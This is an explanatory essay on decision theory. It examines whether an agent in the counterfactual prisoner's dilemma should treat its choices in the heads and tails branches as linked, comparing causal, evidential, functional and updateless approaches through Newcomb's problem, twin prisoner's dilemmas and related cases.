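# Knowing one's own decision algorithm, and whether choices in two branches of a coin flip are linked

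## The coin-flip problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor, usually called Omega in the literature, knows what the agent would do in any situation it might face. Omega flips a fair coin and tells the agent how it landed. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100, and afterwards gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. On tails, Omega makes the same request and offer, except that the $10,000 depends on whether the agent would have paid on heads. The agent must decide whether to hand over the $100.

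A branch is one way the coin could have landed, together with everything that follows from it. The difficulty is that the $10,000 in one branch depends on a choice made in the other, and the other branch never happened. But the agent may know a good deal about its own decision algorithm, the procedure that turns its observations into a choice. If it knows that this procedure would give the same answer on heads as on tails, its current choice seems to settle what it would have chosen in the other branch, and therefore whether it gets the $10,000. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent may reason this way.

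A little notation makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *h* be 1 if the agent pays on heads and 0 if it refuses, and let *t* be 1 if it pays on tails and 0 if it refuses. Then:

Payoff on heads = −100*h* + 10,000*t*

Payoff on tails = −100*t* + 10,000*h*

| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (*h* = 1) | Pay (*t* = 1) | $9,900 | $9,900 |
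| Pay (*h* = 1) | Refuse (*t* = 0) | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse (*h* = 0) | Pay (*t* = 1) | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse (*h* = 0) | Refuse (*t* = 0) | $0 | $0 |

An agent that has just seen heads and treats *t* as settled does better by $100 if it refuses, whatever *t* is. If it would have paid on tails, it gets $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If it would not have paid on tails, it gets nothing by refusing and loses $100 by paying. But if *h* and *t* must be equal, the two middle rows drop out and the payoff on heads becomes 9,900*h*, so paying is better by $9,900. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but there is disagreement about which of the two comparisons the agent should make.

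The order of events also matters, because it rules out any ordinary influence of the choice on the reward. Chris Leong, one of the two people who came up with the problem, set out the order in a 2026 restatement, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. The predictor flips the coin, works out what the agent would have chosen in the other branch, and seals that prediction in an envelope. It then explains the situation and asks for money. The agent chooses, and the predictor opens the envelope. Leong also changed the stakes. The predictor asks for $1, and it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent if the envelope holds a prediction of refusal. An agent who would pay in both branches loses $1 however the coin lands, and one who would refuse in both loses $1 million.

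Readers of these stories can easily mistake which branch the reward or the damage falls in. In the refined version, the damage falls in the branch the agent is in, and only the choice that triggers it is made in the other branch. One commenter thought the damage fell only in the branch that did not happen, and concluded that it did not concern him.

### Counterfactual mugging

The problem is a symmetric version of an older one, counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2009. In that problem, the predictor asks the agent for $100 only if the coin lands tails, and gives nothing in return. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, so it could not commit to a choice beforehand, and it will never meet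 the predictor again.

The problem has a single choice, *t*, with a payoff of −100*t* on tails and 10,000*t* on heads. The choice's value before the flip is its expected payoff over both branches, using the agent's probabilities from before it saw the coin. By this measure, being willing to pay is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. The choice's value after the flip is its payoff in the observed branch alone. If the agent has seen tails, paying costs $100 and changes nothing else that will actually happen.

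In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares only about the branch it is in still has a stake in what it would have done in the other branch, because its own $10,000 depends on that choice. The same agent has no such stake when it sees tails in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, where paying would lose it money even if it knew its own algorithm perfectly. An agent can therefore pay in the first problem and refuse in the second without obvious inconsistency, though this doesn't settle whether it should.

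### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give this version in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

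Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is in the box. But people who take one box nearly always get a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000.

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it causes. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can affect what is in the box, so *q* is the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so the causal decision theorist takes both.

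Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act by what is probable given that the agent does it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the evidential decision theorist takes one box.

Both theories multiply the worth of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Evidential decision theorists use the conditional probability of a state of the world given the act, while causal decision theorists use a probability that tracks causal influence. In one version of the causal theory, which goes back to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis,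 this is the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed that version in 1978, described the contrast as one between an act's value as news and its effectiveness in getting the agent what it wants.

On heads in the coin-flip problem, a causal decision theorist reasons much as in Newcomb's problem. Paying now cannot change the sealed prediction, so *t* stays the same and paying loses $100. An evidential decision theorist must first estimate how probable it is that they would have paid on tails, given that they pay on heads. If that is very probable, and if refusing on heads would make it just as probable that they would have refused on tails, evidential decision theory strongly favors paying.

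### Playing against an exact copy

The coin-flip problem takes its name from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who cannot communicate each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the relevant variant, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, or at least someone who reasons exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payoffs at $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

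The variable *c* is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and *c′* records the copy's choice in the same way. The agent's payoff is then 1,000(1 − *c*) + 1,000,000*c′*. This has the same form as −100*h* + 10,000*t*, in that the agent's own generosity costs it a small, certain sum and the other party's generosity brings it a much larger one. The causal decision theorist defects because the copy is in another room and nothing the agent does will affect it. The evidential decision theorist cooperates because doing so is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates too.

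David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces a version of Newcomb's problem. In both problems the agent can take or leave a thousand dollars, and its choice has no causal effect on whether it also gets a million. In Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction. One way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch, so a million that depends on a replica's choice is a special case of Newcomb's problem. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, which here is the other prisoner.

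Lewis added that the replica need not be a good one. The two standard theories recommend different choices as soon as the agent's average estimate of the probability that agent and replica will decide alike exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small sum divided by the large one. For a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance. Lewis himself would have taken the thousand however reliable the replica was, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million.

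If the copy in the other room is replaced with the agent as it would have been had the coin landed the other way, the result is close to the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. One remaining difference is that both prisoners exist, but only one branch of the coin flip happens. Another is that an exact copy faces the same situation, but the agent sees heads in one branch and tails in the other. Much of the later argument is about whether seeing different results is enough to break the link between the agent's choices in the two branches.

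An agent's choice can be correlated with something the agent cares about without the two being linked. The usual example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of evidential decision theory, the agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. That looks like a mistake, since giving up smoking would not remove the lesion.

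Yudkowsky and Soares think a predictor differs from the lesion because a competent prediction depends on what the agent's decision algorithm returns. If the algorithm returned something else, the prediction would have been different too. The lesion does not depend on the algorithm. Under their functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. An agent that follows this theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperates with its copy and goes on smoking. In the coin-flip problem, the two choices are linked in this stronger sense if one would have been different had the other been different, not merely if they usually match.

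### Choosing a policy instead of an act

So far the agent has been choosing an act, either paying or refusing once the coin has landed heads. It could instead choose a policy, a rule that assigns a choice to every possible observation. With two observations and two choices, there are four policies, which are the four rows of the table. A policy's expected payoff before the flip is half the sum of its two payoffs, or 4,950(*h* + *t*). Paying on both sides is worth $9,900, paying on only one side is worth $4,950, and always refusing is worth nothing.

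However, switching from acts to policies does not by itself lead the agent to pay. Suppose the agent sees heads and scores each of the four policies by its payoff on heads alone. The best policy is then to refuse on heads and pay on tails, which yields $10,000, so the agent refuses. If it had seen tails, the same reasoning would have led it to pick the opposite policy, refusing on tails and paying on heads, so it would have refused then too. Because the agent refuses in both branches, it collects nothing in either.

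*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents decision problems as diagrams of causes that include the agent's decision rule as well as its decision. The paper separates two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act. The agent must select a decision rule rather than a decision, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that makes both changes scores policies by their value before the flip, even after it has seen the coin. Updateless decision theory is the view that an agent should act on the policy with the highest score. In the table, that policy is the first row, and the agent pays whichever way the coin lands.

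*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses observation counterfactuals to introduce the seemingly odd idea of ignoring something one knows. An action counterfactual is the familiar question "what if I did something else?", while an observation counterfactual is "what if I had seen something else?" Observation counterfactuals can matter even when no predictor has announced a forecast of what the agent will do.

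In the example card game, Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it. A second player, who is very good at predicting her behaviour, then estimates the probability that the card is high, and Alice loses more the higher the estimate. If she shows a low card, the estimate drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, the second player can infer that a hidden card is high. To keep a high card secret, she therefore has to hide low cards too. As in counterfactual mugging, she accepts a loss in the situation she is in for the sake of one she is not in.

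*Embedded Agency* also notes that the updateless approach only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all the situations that might arise. The earlier self can foresee both outcomes of a single coin flip, which is part of the reason coin-flip cases are useful for testing the approach.

### How the disagreement arose

A game close to the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma appeared on LessWrong nine years before anyone used that name. In September 2010, a user called Emile posted a variation on counterfactual mugging involving an alien abduction. A commenter on the post proposed another game, in which the predictor flips a coin and then has you play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of you that got the other side. The commenter thought the answer was clear and offered the game to make counterfactual mugging more intuitive.

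The replies included a short version of the later dispute. One participant claimed that an agent following timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky similar to functional decision theory, would defect because cooperating could not improve anything in the real situation. Another pointed out that the output of the agent's algorithm also determines what the agent would do in the other branch, and therefore what the predictor actually predicts. The first participant accepted the correction.

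The symmetric problem in its present form dates from December 2019. Leong had asked on the forum why anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging, and found none of the usual answers convincing. He and another forum writer, Cousin_it, then independently came up with the symmetric version, and Leong published it on 21 December under its current name. It appealed to both of them because caring about the other branch seemed to pay off with certainty. An agent that cares about the other branch ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that doesn't ends up with nothing. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* repeats those figures.

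But they hold only if an agent that ignores the other branch really does refuse in both, and this was disputed almost at once. When Cousin_it first described the problem, someone replied that an agent so strongly correlated with its counterfactual copy would pay even under evidential decision theory. The answer was that the copy sees a different side of the coin, so its action need not be correlated with the agent's.

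In a longer exchange under Leong's own post, a critic argued that paying in the symmetric problem doesn't require the agent to care about other branches, because the two choices are linked and the agent's choice therefore brings it the money in its own branch. Leong wanted to model the choices as independent, leaving out what the agent knows about how it decides. He took the poor result of choosing act by act as a reason to evaluate policies. He later granted that an agent might well know it would choose the same way in both branches without yet knowing what it would choose, and he looked for a version of the problem that avoided the objection.

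Three positions come out of this exchange. The first is to build the link into the model. An agent that knows it would choose alike in both branches then supposes that both choices change together, and it pays to get the $10,000 in its own branch. The second is to leave the link out and hold the other branch's choice fixed while varying the present one. Refusing is then better by $100 for any agent that evaluates single acts by their payoff in its own branch. The third is to choose one policy for both branches by its value before the flip, so the agent pays whether or not its two choices are linked.

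## The case for linking the two decisions

The argument for building the link into the model came from the critic who replied to Leong's 2019 post, and who thought the agent could justify paying without evaluating policies or caring about the other branch. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The predictor has already made its prediction. The prediction is a fact about the heads branch, where the agent is, even though the agent cannot see it.
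2. The prediction matches what the agent would have done on tails, because the predictor is reliable.
3. What the agent would have done on tails matches what it does now, because the same decision algorithm handles both cases and the side of the coin gives it no reason to treat them differently.
4. So if the agent pays, the predictor has predicted payment and hands over $10,000. If the agent refuses, the predictor has predicted refusal and hands over nothing.
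5. Paying therefore leaves the agent $9,900 better off, in the branch it is actually in.

The first two steps are part of the problem as stated, though people resist the first. In the 2026 discussion of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, the commenter who dismissed the threatened damage argued that it could happen only through a version of himself that did not exist. Another commenter replied that, once we suppose the scenario happens, the prediction is a fact within it. The agent doesn't know this fact but can guess it with great accuracy. Although the tails branch is hypothetical, the envelope is on the table in the heads branch.

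The third step is a claim about the agent that is false for some agents. The fourth step is the one decision theorists disagree about, because it infers "if I chose differently now, the other choice would have been different too" from "my two choices match". The critic readily accepted this inference, described the payment as "logically causing" the reward, and considered the case equivalent to Newcomb's problem.

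None of the five steps mentions the welfare of the agent who sees tails, so the argument would still hold if we valued everything that happens on tails at zero. The critic pointed out that "considering other branches" can mean taking account of what one would do there, because a predictor has acted on it, or acting for the benefit of the self who lives there. This argument relies only on the first meaning. For the same reason, the critic saw no inconsistency in paying here and refusing in counterfactual mugging.

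Decision theorists have at least three ways of defending the fourth step, and these rest on different facts about the agent.

### Conditional probability

An evidential decision theorist needs no special notion of dependence. On heads, the agent asks how likely it is that it would have paid on tails, first supposing that it pays now and then supposing that it refuses. In the notation used earlier, where *h* and *t* are 1 for paying on heads and on tails:

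Value of paying = −100 + 10,000 × P(*t* = 1 | *h* = 1)

Value of refusing = 10,000 × P(*t* = 1 | *h* = 0)

Paying has the higher value when the difference between the two probabilities is large enough to cover the $100:

P(*t* = 1 | *h* = 1) − P(*t* = 1 | *h* = 0) > 100 / 10,000 = 0.01

The agent should therefore pay if payment on tails is more than one percentage point more likely given payment on heads than given refusal. This is a weak requirement. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, paying is worth $5,900 and refusing $5,000. In Leong's refined version, with $1 at stake against $1 million, the difference only has to exceed one in a million.

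The condition concerns the difference between the two probabilities, so high probabilities are not enough. An agent might be 99% likely to have paid on tails if it pays on heads, and 98.5% likely if it refuses on heads. Its choices would nearly always match if it paid, but refusing would be worth more ($9,850, compared with $9,800 for paying). If the agent's choices are equally likely to match whether it pays or refuses, they must match more than 50.5% of the time to meet the condition, which is Lewis's threshold for the prisoner's dilemma with these stakes.

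The difference has to be slightly larger if the predictor is fallible. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice on tails, and its errors don't depend on what the agent does on heads. Then only 80% of the difference carries over to the prediction, so the difference has to exceed 0.0125.

The causal decision theorist uses the same probability for both acts, so the difference is zero and the agent refuses. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, objects that this method assigns acts values that the agent should not expect to receive. Suppose an agent whose choices are strongly linked begins 99% sure that it would refuse on tails. By the causal calculation, paying is worth −$100 plus 1% of $10,000, which comes to $0, and refusing is worth $100. But the agent knows that if it does pay, it will almost certainly end up with $9,900. Carlsmith makes this point about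 two copies of a computer program, and finds it odd to choose by a number that one would reject on learning what one had chosen.

The evidential condition is too broad because it counts correlations of every kind. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derives an inequality of the same form for a very different, hypothetical case, in which the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes people fond of cats and also makes some of them ill. Being fond of cats brings a small benefit, and the illness is a large harm. Someone following evidential decision theory gives up cats if the probability of illness given fondness exceeds the probability given indifference by more than the small benefit divided by the large harm. Altair objects that there should be no such threshold, since avoiding cats does not remove the parasite.

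Defenders of evidential decision theory have an answer to some of these cases. If the parasite works by making people want cats, a person who notices this desire already has evidence of infection, and acting on the desire provides no further evidence. Carlsmith thinks this reply works when the agent can see what is influencing it, which is a strong condition.

Levinstein and Soares use a case that avoids this reply. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not. Suppose she receives the letter. Given that she pays, she almost certainly has no termites, so by evidential decision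 theory she should pay. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and it leaves her $1,000 poorer either way. If the link in the coin-flip problem were only a correlation of this sort, the critic's argument would have the same flaw as this argument for paying.

### One function with many instances

Functional decision theory is meant to keep the useful correlations and drop the others. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) start from the fact that a mathematical function gives the same output for the same input wherever it is computed. An agent's decision algorithm is such a function. If a copy or a predictor also computes the function's output, its result depends on the function just as the agent's act does. They call this subjunctive dependence, and it requires no signal between the agent and the copy or predictor.

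Altair illustrates the idea with an example adapted from Yudkowsky. Mayan engineers build a calculator out of cords and pegs, while mapmakers in Song dynasty China, who have had no contact with the Mayans, automate the abacus. Both groups set their machines to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Someone who hasn't worked out the product should think there is a 50% chance that the third digit of each result is even. But if they learn that the Chinese machine shows an odd third digit, they should be sure that the Mayan machine does too.

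An ordinary causal diagram wrongly treats the two machines' results as independent, because it has no arrow from one machine to the other. Adding a shared physical cause doesn't help. Once the observer knows the physical state of both machines, that cause provides no further information, and the diagram again treats the results as independent. Adding a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine, fixes the problem. In timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, the agent adds a similar node for the output of its own decision algorithm.

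Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in what the agent imagines changing. Both theories use an operation written "do", which sets one variable from outside and changes only what is downstream of it. The causal theorist weighs each state of the world by P(state | do(act = *a*)), and the functional theorist by P(state | do(algorithm's output = *a*)). In the coin-flip problem, the sealed prediction is downstream of the algorithm but not of the act, so setting the act leaves the prediction unchanged. If the algorithm returns the same answer for both sides of the coin, setting its output to "pay" also makes the prediction "pay". The 0.01 condition still applies, but these new probabilities raise the difference from zero to one.

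This test for dependence gives sensible results in the troublesome cases. The homeowner's algorithm affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites, so she keeps her $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed agent that knows this should take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on its decision. But a prediction can depend on an agent's decision even if the predictor does not run a copy of the agent. In another case from the paper, Death finds his victims by consulting an appointment book, and the entries still depend on the victims' decisions if the book is reliable.

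However, this guarantee doesn't cover the coin-flip problem. Levinstein and Soares say that instances of one function give the same output when they receive the same input, and the inputs include the agent's observations. Here one instance receives "heads" and the other "tails", so the same algorithm could return "pay" for one and "refuse" for the other.

The functional theorist can try to close the gap by finding a smaller function inside the larger one. If the agent notes how the coin landed, sets that aside and then works only from the stakes and the predictor's reliability, the part that decides receives the same input in both branches. Whether an agent works this way depends on the agent. Levinstein and Soares accept that their theory needs an account of when two different computations are similar enough to vary together, and that nobody has a full one yet.

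### Symmetry between reasoners

The first person to object to Cousin_it's version of the problem in 2019 mentioned superrationality before mentioning evidential decision theory. Douglas Hofstadter introduced the idea of superrationality in a *Scientific American* column in 1983, and Altair credits it with inspiring timeless decision theory. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) explains that superrational players take their choices to be correlated because they reason identically. They don't suppose that one choice causes the other, forward or backward in time.

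The argument applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped choices. Two perfectly rational players in such a game face the same problem. If the problem has one rational solution, both will find it. Each can therefore consider only the outcomes in which they choose the same action, and pick the best one. *Superrational types* (2018) includes a short proof that there is always a best one. When all players in a symmetric game choose the same action, they get the same payoff, so the shared action that is best for one player is best for all. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) adds that the solution is unique if the game has no ties.

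We can treat the agent on heads and the agent on tails as two players. The game is symmetric, since each can pay $100 and each gets $10,000 if the other would pay. The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to refuse. Superrational players pay, because they compare only two outcomes, $9,900 each if both pay and nothing if both refuse.

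Superrationality requires less similarity between the players than functional decision theory does. They can be strangers with very different brains, as long as each reasons perfectly and knows that the other does. But it assumes that there is only one rational answer. A causal decision theorist can accept that assumption and believe that the answer is to refuse. Two such players also choose alike, and each correctly predicts that the other will refuse. To infer "I should pay" from "we will choose alike", each player must treat their own conclusion as still open and the other's as varying with it. This is the fourth step of the critic's argument again, so symmetry is better support for the claim that the choices match than for the inference that each player should pay.

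The coin-flip problem makes one of Hofstadter's requirements easier to meet. Two people in separate rooms may well doubt each other's rationality, but here the other player is the same agent, with the same training and habits of thought, after the coin landed the other way.

### The green room and the blue room

Leong's original post had already rejected an appeal to copies because the agent's other self sees a different side of the coin. The critic answered with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. Their inputs differ, but we should still expect both to cooperate or both to defect. The critic argued that the coin is like the wall color, in that the agent can learn from it which copy it is but gets no reason to choose one action over another.

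The wiki entry *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version that fits this reading. In it, the agent and her twin know that they reason the same way, using the same considerations. They don't have to see the same things, and wall color would not normally be one of those considerations.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with hats. If one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one, they may no longer draw the same doodles on their whiteboards, but their choices about the money will probably still agree. He contrasts the hats with a light that comes on for one copy when the other has already chosen. Some people who see such a light start to think that they can't affect the other choice and might as well defect. The light changes how they reason, so unlike the hats, it can weaken the link between the choices.

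By this test, the coin result looks more like an irrelevant difference, such as wearing a different hat. Swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout the problem changes nothing else, at least when the stakes are equal. This holds even for an agent that sees heads and is tempted by the rule "refuse on heads, pay on tails", because the same motive would have led it to the opposite rule if the coin had landed tails.

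Levinstein and Soares make a similar argument about character. In a case called Psychopath Button, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. On their preferred reading, being a psychopath means being disposed to act in certain ways. So an agent who imagines pressing the button should also imagine being the kind of person who would do such things in similar circumstances. If imagining a different decision can involve imagining a different disposition, then imagining a different decision on heads can plausibly involve imagining a different decision on tails.

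The colored rooms example gives good reason to think that a sensible agent would choose alike in both branches of the coin flip, but it doesn't show that the agent must. Someone could build an agent that ignores the analogy and follows one rule for green rooms and another for blue. The third step of the argument would fail for that agent.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and impossible alternatives

The critic also wanted to explain why an agent should hold some known facts fixed while it deliberates, but not others. Leong had tried to state the principle behind refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. He proposed that anything the agent knows before it decides must be true in every alternative it considers, so an agent that has seen tails should consider only alternatives in which the coin landed tails. The critic replied that this principle does not distinguish facts that depend on the agent's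 decision from facts that do not, and used Parfit's hitchhiker to show the difference.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is stranded in the desert. A driver will take it to town only if she expects it to pay her when they arrive, and she is an excellent judge of whether it will. Once they are in town, paying can neither cause the ride nor give the agent any new evidence about whether it happens, so agents following either standard theory, causal or evidential, keep their money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares count this among the problems in which agents following functional decision theory do better than those following either standard theory.

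Suppose the driver is never wrong. She gave the agent a ride because its algorithm returns "pay" when asked for money in town. If the agent now refuses, that algorithm has returned "pay" in her prediction and "refuse" in reality for the same input, which no function can do. Getting the ride and then refusing to pay is therefore logically impossible, or "counterpossible" in the critic's term. When an agent in town considers what would happen if it refused, it should not hold the ride fixed, even if it remembers the ride clearly.

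Counterfactual mugging involves no such impossibility, because everything the agent has observed is consistent with either choice. The agent has seen the coin land tails, and its algorithm had no effect on the coin. If it refuses to pay, the predictor would not have rewarded it on heads. The agent can therefore hold its observations fixed and still keep its $100.

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma falls somewhere between the two. On heads, the tempting outcome is to refuse and still collect $10,000, which requires the agent to be one that would have paid on tails. The driver predicted what the agent would do in the situation it ends up in, whereas the envelope holds a prediction about a situation with a different input. An algorithm can refuse on heads and pay on tails without contradiction, so the tempting outcome is impossible only if we also assume that this agent's algorithm ignores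 the coin. The critic accordingly made a milder claim when comparing the two branches, that the agent's two policies are "very unlikely" to differ. That is a claim about probability, and it is closer to the evidential argument than the language of logical impossibility suggests.

The agent must also reason about an impossible alternative. If its algorithm returns "pay", then to decide whether to refuse, it has to ask what would be true if the algorithm returned "refuse". This is like asking what would be true if the product of two particular numbers had a different third digit. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so answering the question requires special rules. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that no complete set of these rules exists, but they think the right answers are clear enough in the cases they discuss.

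The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do refuse. The alternative might work well for the critic in the coin-flip problem, provided that "this problem" covers both sides of the coin. However, Schwarz does not propose it to rescue the theory, whose recommendation in the twin prisoner's dilemma he calls insane.

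### Whether the prediction and the choice merely share a cause

A causal decision theorist can accept every correlation in the critic's argument and still refuse. The prediction and the choice agree because the agent's character before the flip produced both, much as smoking and cancer share a cause in the smoking lesion case. Refusing now does not change that earlier character, so it does not change what is in the envelope.

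The commenter who in 2026 defended the reality of the prediction agreed that the prediction and the choice share a cause and that neither causes the other. He thought the agent should still pay, because anyone who refuses can foresee the punishment, and an agent that doesn't foresee it has a faulty decision process. This doesn't answer the causal theorist, who may foresee the punishment too. In the lesion case, cancer can also be foreseen from smoking, and most people think that is no reason to stop.

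A better answer builds on Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast between a lesion and a prediction. In the coin-flip problem, the shared cause is the agent's decision algorithm, and deliberating means running it. The agent therefore has no reason to imagine its act changing while the algorithm's output stays the same.

This answer allows that the common-cause reply is sometimes correct. In Murder Lesion, which Levinstein and Soares take from the philosopher James Joyce, an agent has a chance to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more inclined to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so that they miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting is worth 10 and not shooting is worth 0. In one version of the case, the lesion affects some people's actions by overriding their reasoning. An agent's reasoning makes a difference only when nothing overrides it, and then the correlation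 between shooting and the lesion no longer matters. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10, or 2, so the agent should shoot. Likewise, if someone would pay on both sides of the coin because of a compulsion that bypassed deliberation, deciding to pay would not get them the $10,000.

A causal theorist may object that the algorithm's output was settled before the coin was tossed. Carlsmith replies that in a deterministic world the same is true of everything an agent does. If I can choose whether to raise my hand even though the past already settles whether I will, then being settled in advance does not prevent choice. He imagines two identical programs in identical rooms, far apart, each with a whiteboard. Either program can get any message it likes onto the other's whiteboard by writing it on its own. Leslie (1991) had earlier coined "quasi-causing" for this relation, in a story about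 a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. He did not consider it true causation, but thought it just as good for making sure that something gets done.

A causal theorist can still object that my deliberation causes my hand to move but not my double's. The dispute is then about whether causal dependence is the only kind that should guide a choice, and Levinstein and Soares try to show that a theory restricted to it goes wrong. In their case Death on Olympus, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving in either city is worth 1,000 and dying there is worth 0. Surviving on Olympus is worth −1 because of the cost of the climb, but dying there is worth 500 because the agent gets to talk to the gods.

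Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in one of the cities than on the mountain, so a causal decision theorist never climbs. But Death is a perfect predictor, so an agent who chooses a city dies there and gets 0, while an agent who climbs gets 500. The argument against climbing relies on outcomes, such as surviving in Aleppo, that the agent knows will not happen.

The argument for refusing on heads has the same structure, because it compares outcomes in which the two choices differ. A causal theorist who accepts the unwelcome result in Newcomb's problem can do so again on Olympus, saying that the climber passes up a better option each time. A causal theorist who concedes the Olympus case need not concede the coin case. Death predicts the choice the agent is making, whereas the envelope concerns the choice the agent would make if the coin had landed the other way. The case for paying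 still depends on the agent being right that it would treat the two sides alike.

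## The case for holding the other decision fixed

Even if an agent knows that it would treat heads and tails alike, it may be wrong to use that knowledge when deciding what to do. It could instead hold *t* fixed, whatever its value, and vary only *h*. Causal decision theorists do this because they think nothing the agent does now can affect *t*. Leong did the same, but for a very different purpose. Puzzles about agents who forget give another reason for caution, because linking two choices in them can make an agent count the same payoff twice.

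### Dominance and the sealed envelope

The prediction is already in the envelope when the predictor asks for the $100, so refusing leaves the agent $100 better off whatever the prediction is. In decision theory, refusing is said to dominate paying because it does better in every possible state of the world.

Dominance is a safe guide only if the act has no influence on which state obtains. Locking a bicycle makes theft less likely, so its owner can't dismiss locking it as wasted effort on the grounds that the bicycle will either be stolen anyway or be safe without a lock. Causal decision theorists take the relevant influence to be causal. The agent cannot causally affect an envelope that the predictor has already sealed, so they think the dominance argument for refusing succeeds.

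Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out this argument for Newcomb's problem, along with a related one that some people find very compelling. The related argument can be applied to the coin flip by supposing that the agent could read the prediction before choosing. If it read that it would have paid on tails, it would keep its $100 and collect the $10,000. If it read that it would have refused, it would keep its $100 and avoid a pointless loss. The agent therefore knows that a better-informed version of itself would refuse, and it seems odd to do the opposite merely because it knows less.

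Evidential decision theorists agree about the agent that has read the prediction, since its choice no longer gives it evidence about what is in the envelope. Functional decision theorists have less reason to agree, because their agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker even though it already knows that she gave it the ride.

Both arguments assume something about what would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. On the usual philosophical account, we answer such questions by considering possible worlds where the agent makes the other choice but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual world. David Lewis worked out the details in 1979. Suppose the agent refuses on heads. The most similar world in which it pays has the same history until shortly before the choice, when a small violation of the laws of nature (a "small miracle") leads the agent to pay. The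 laws hold from then on. The predictor sealed the envelope before the miracle, so the envelope contains the same prediction in both worlds.

Philosophers call this a non-backtracking account, because it lets us suppose a different act without supposing a different past. The critic who defended the link was backtracking when he reasoned from a different choice on heads to a different algorithm, and from there to a different prediction.

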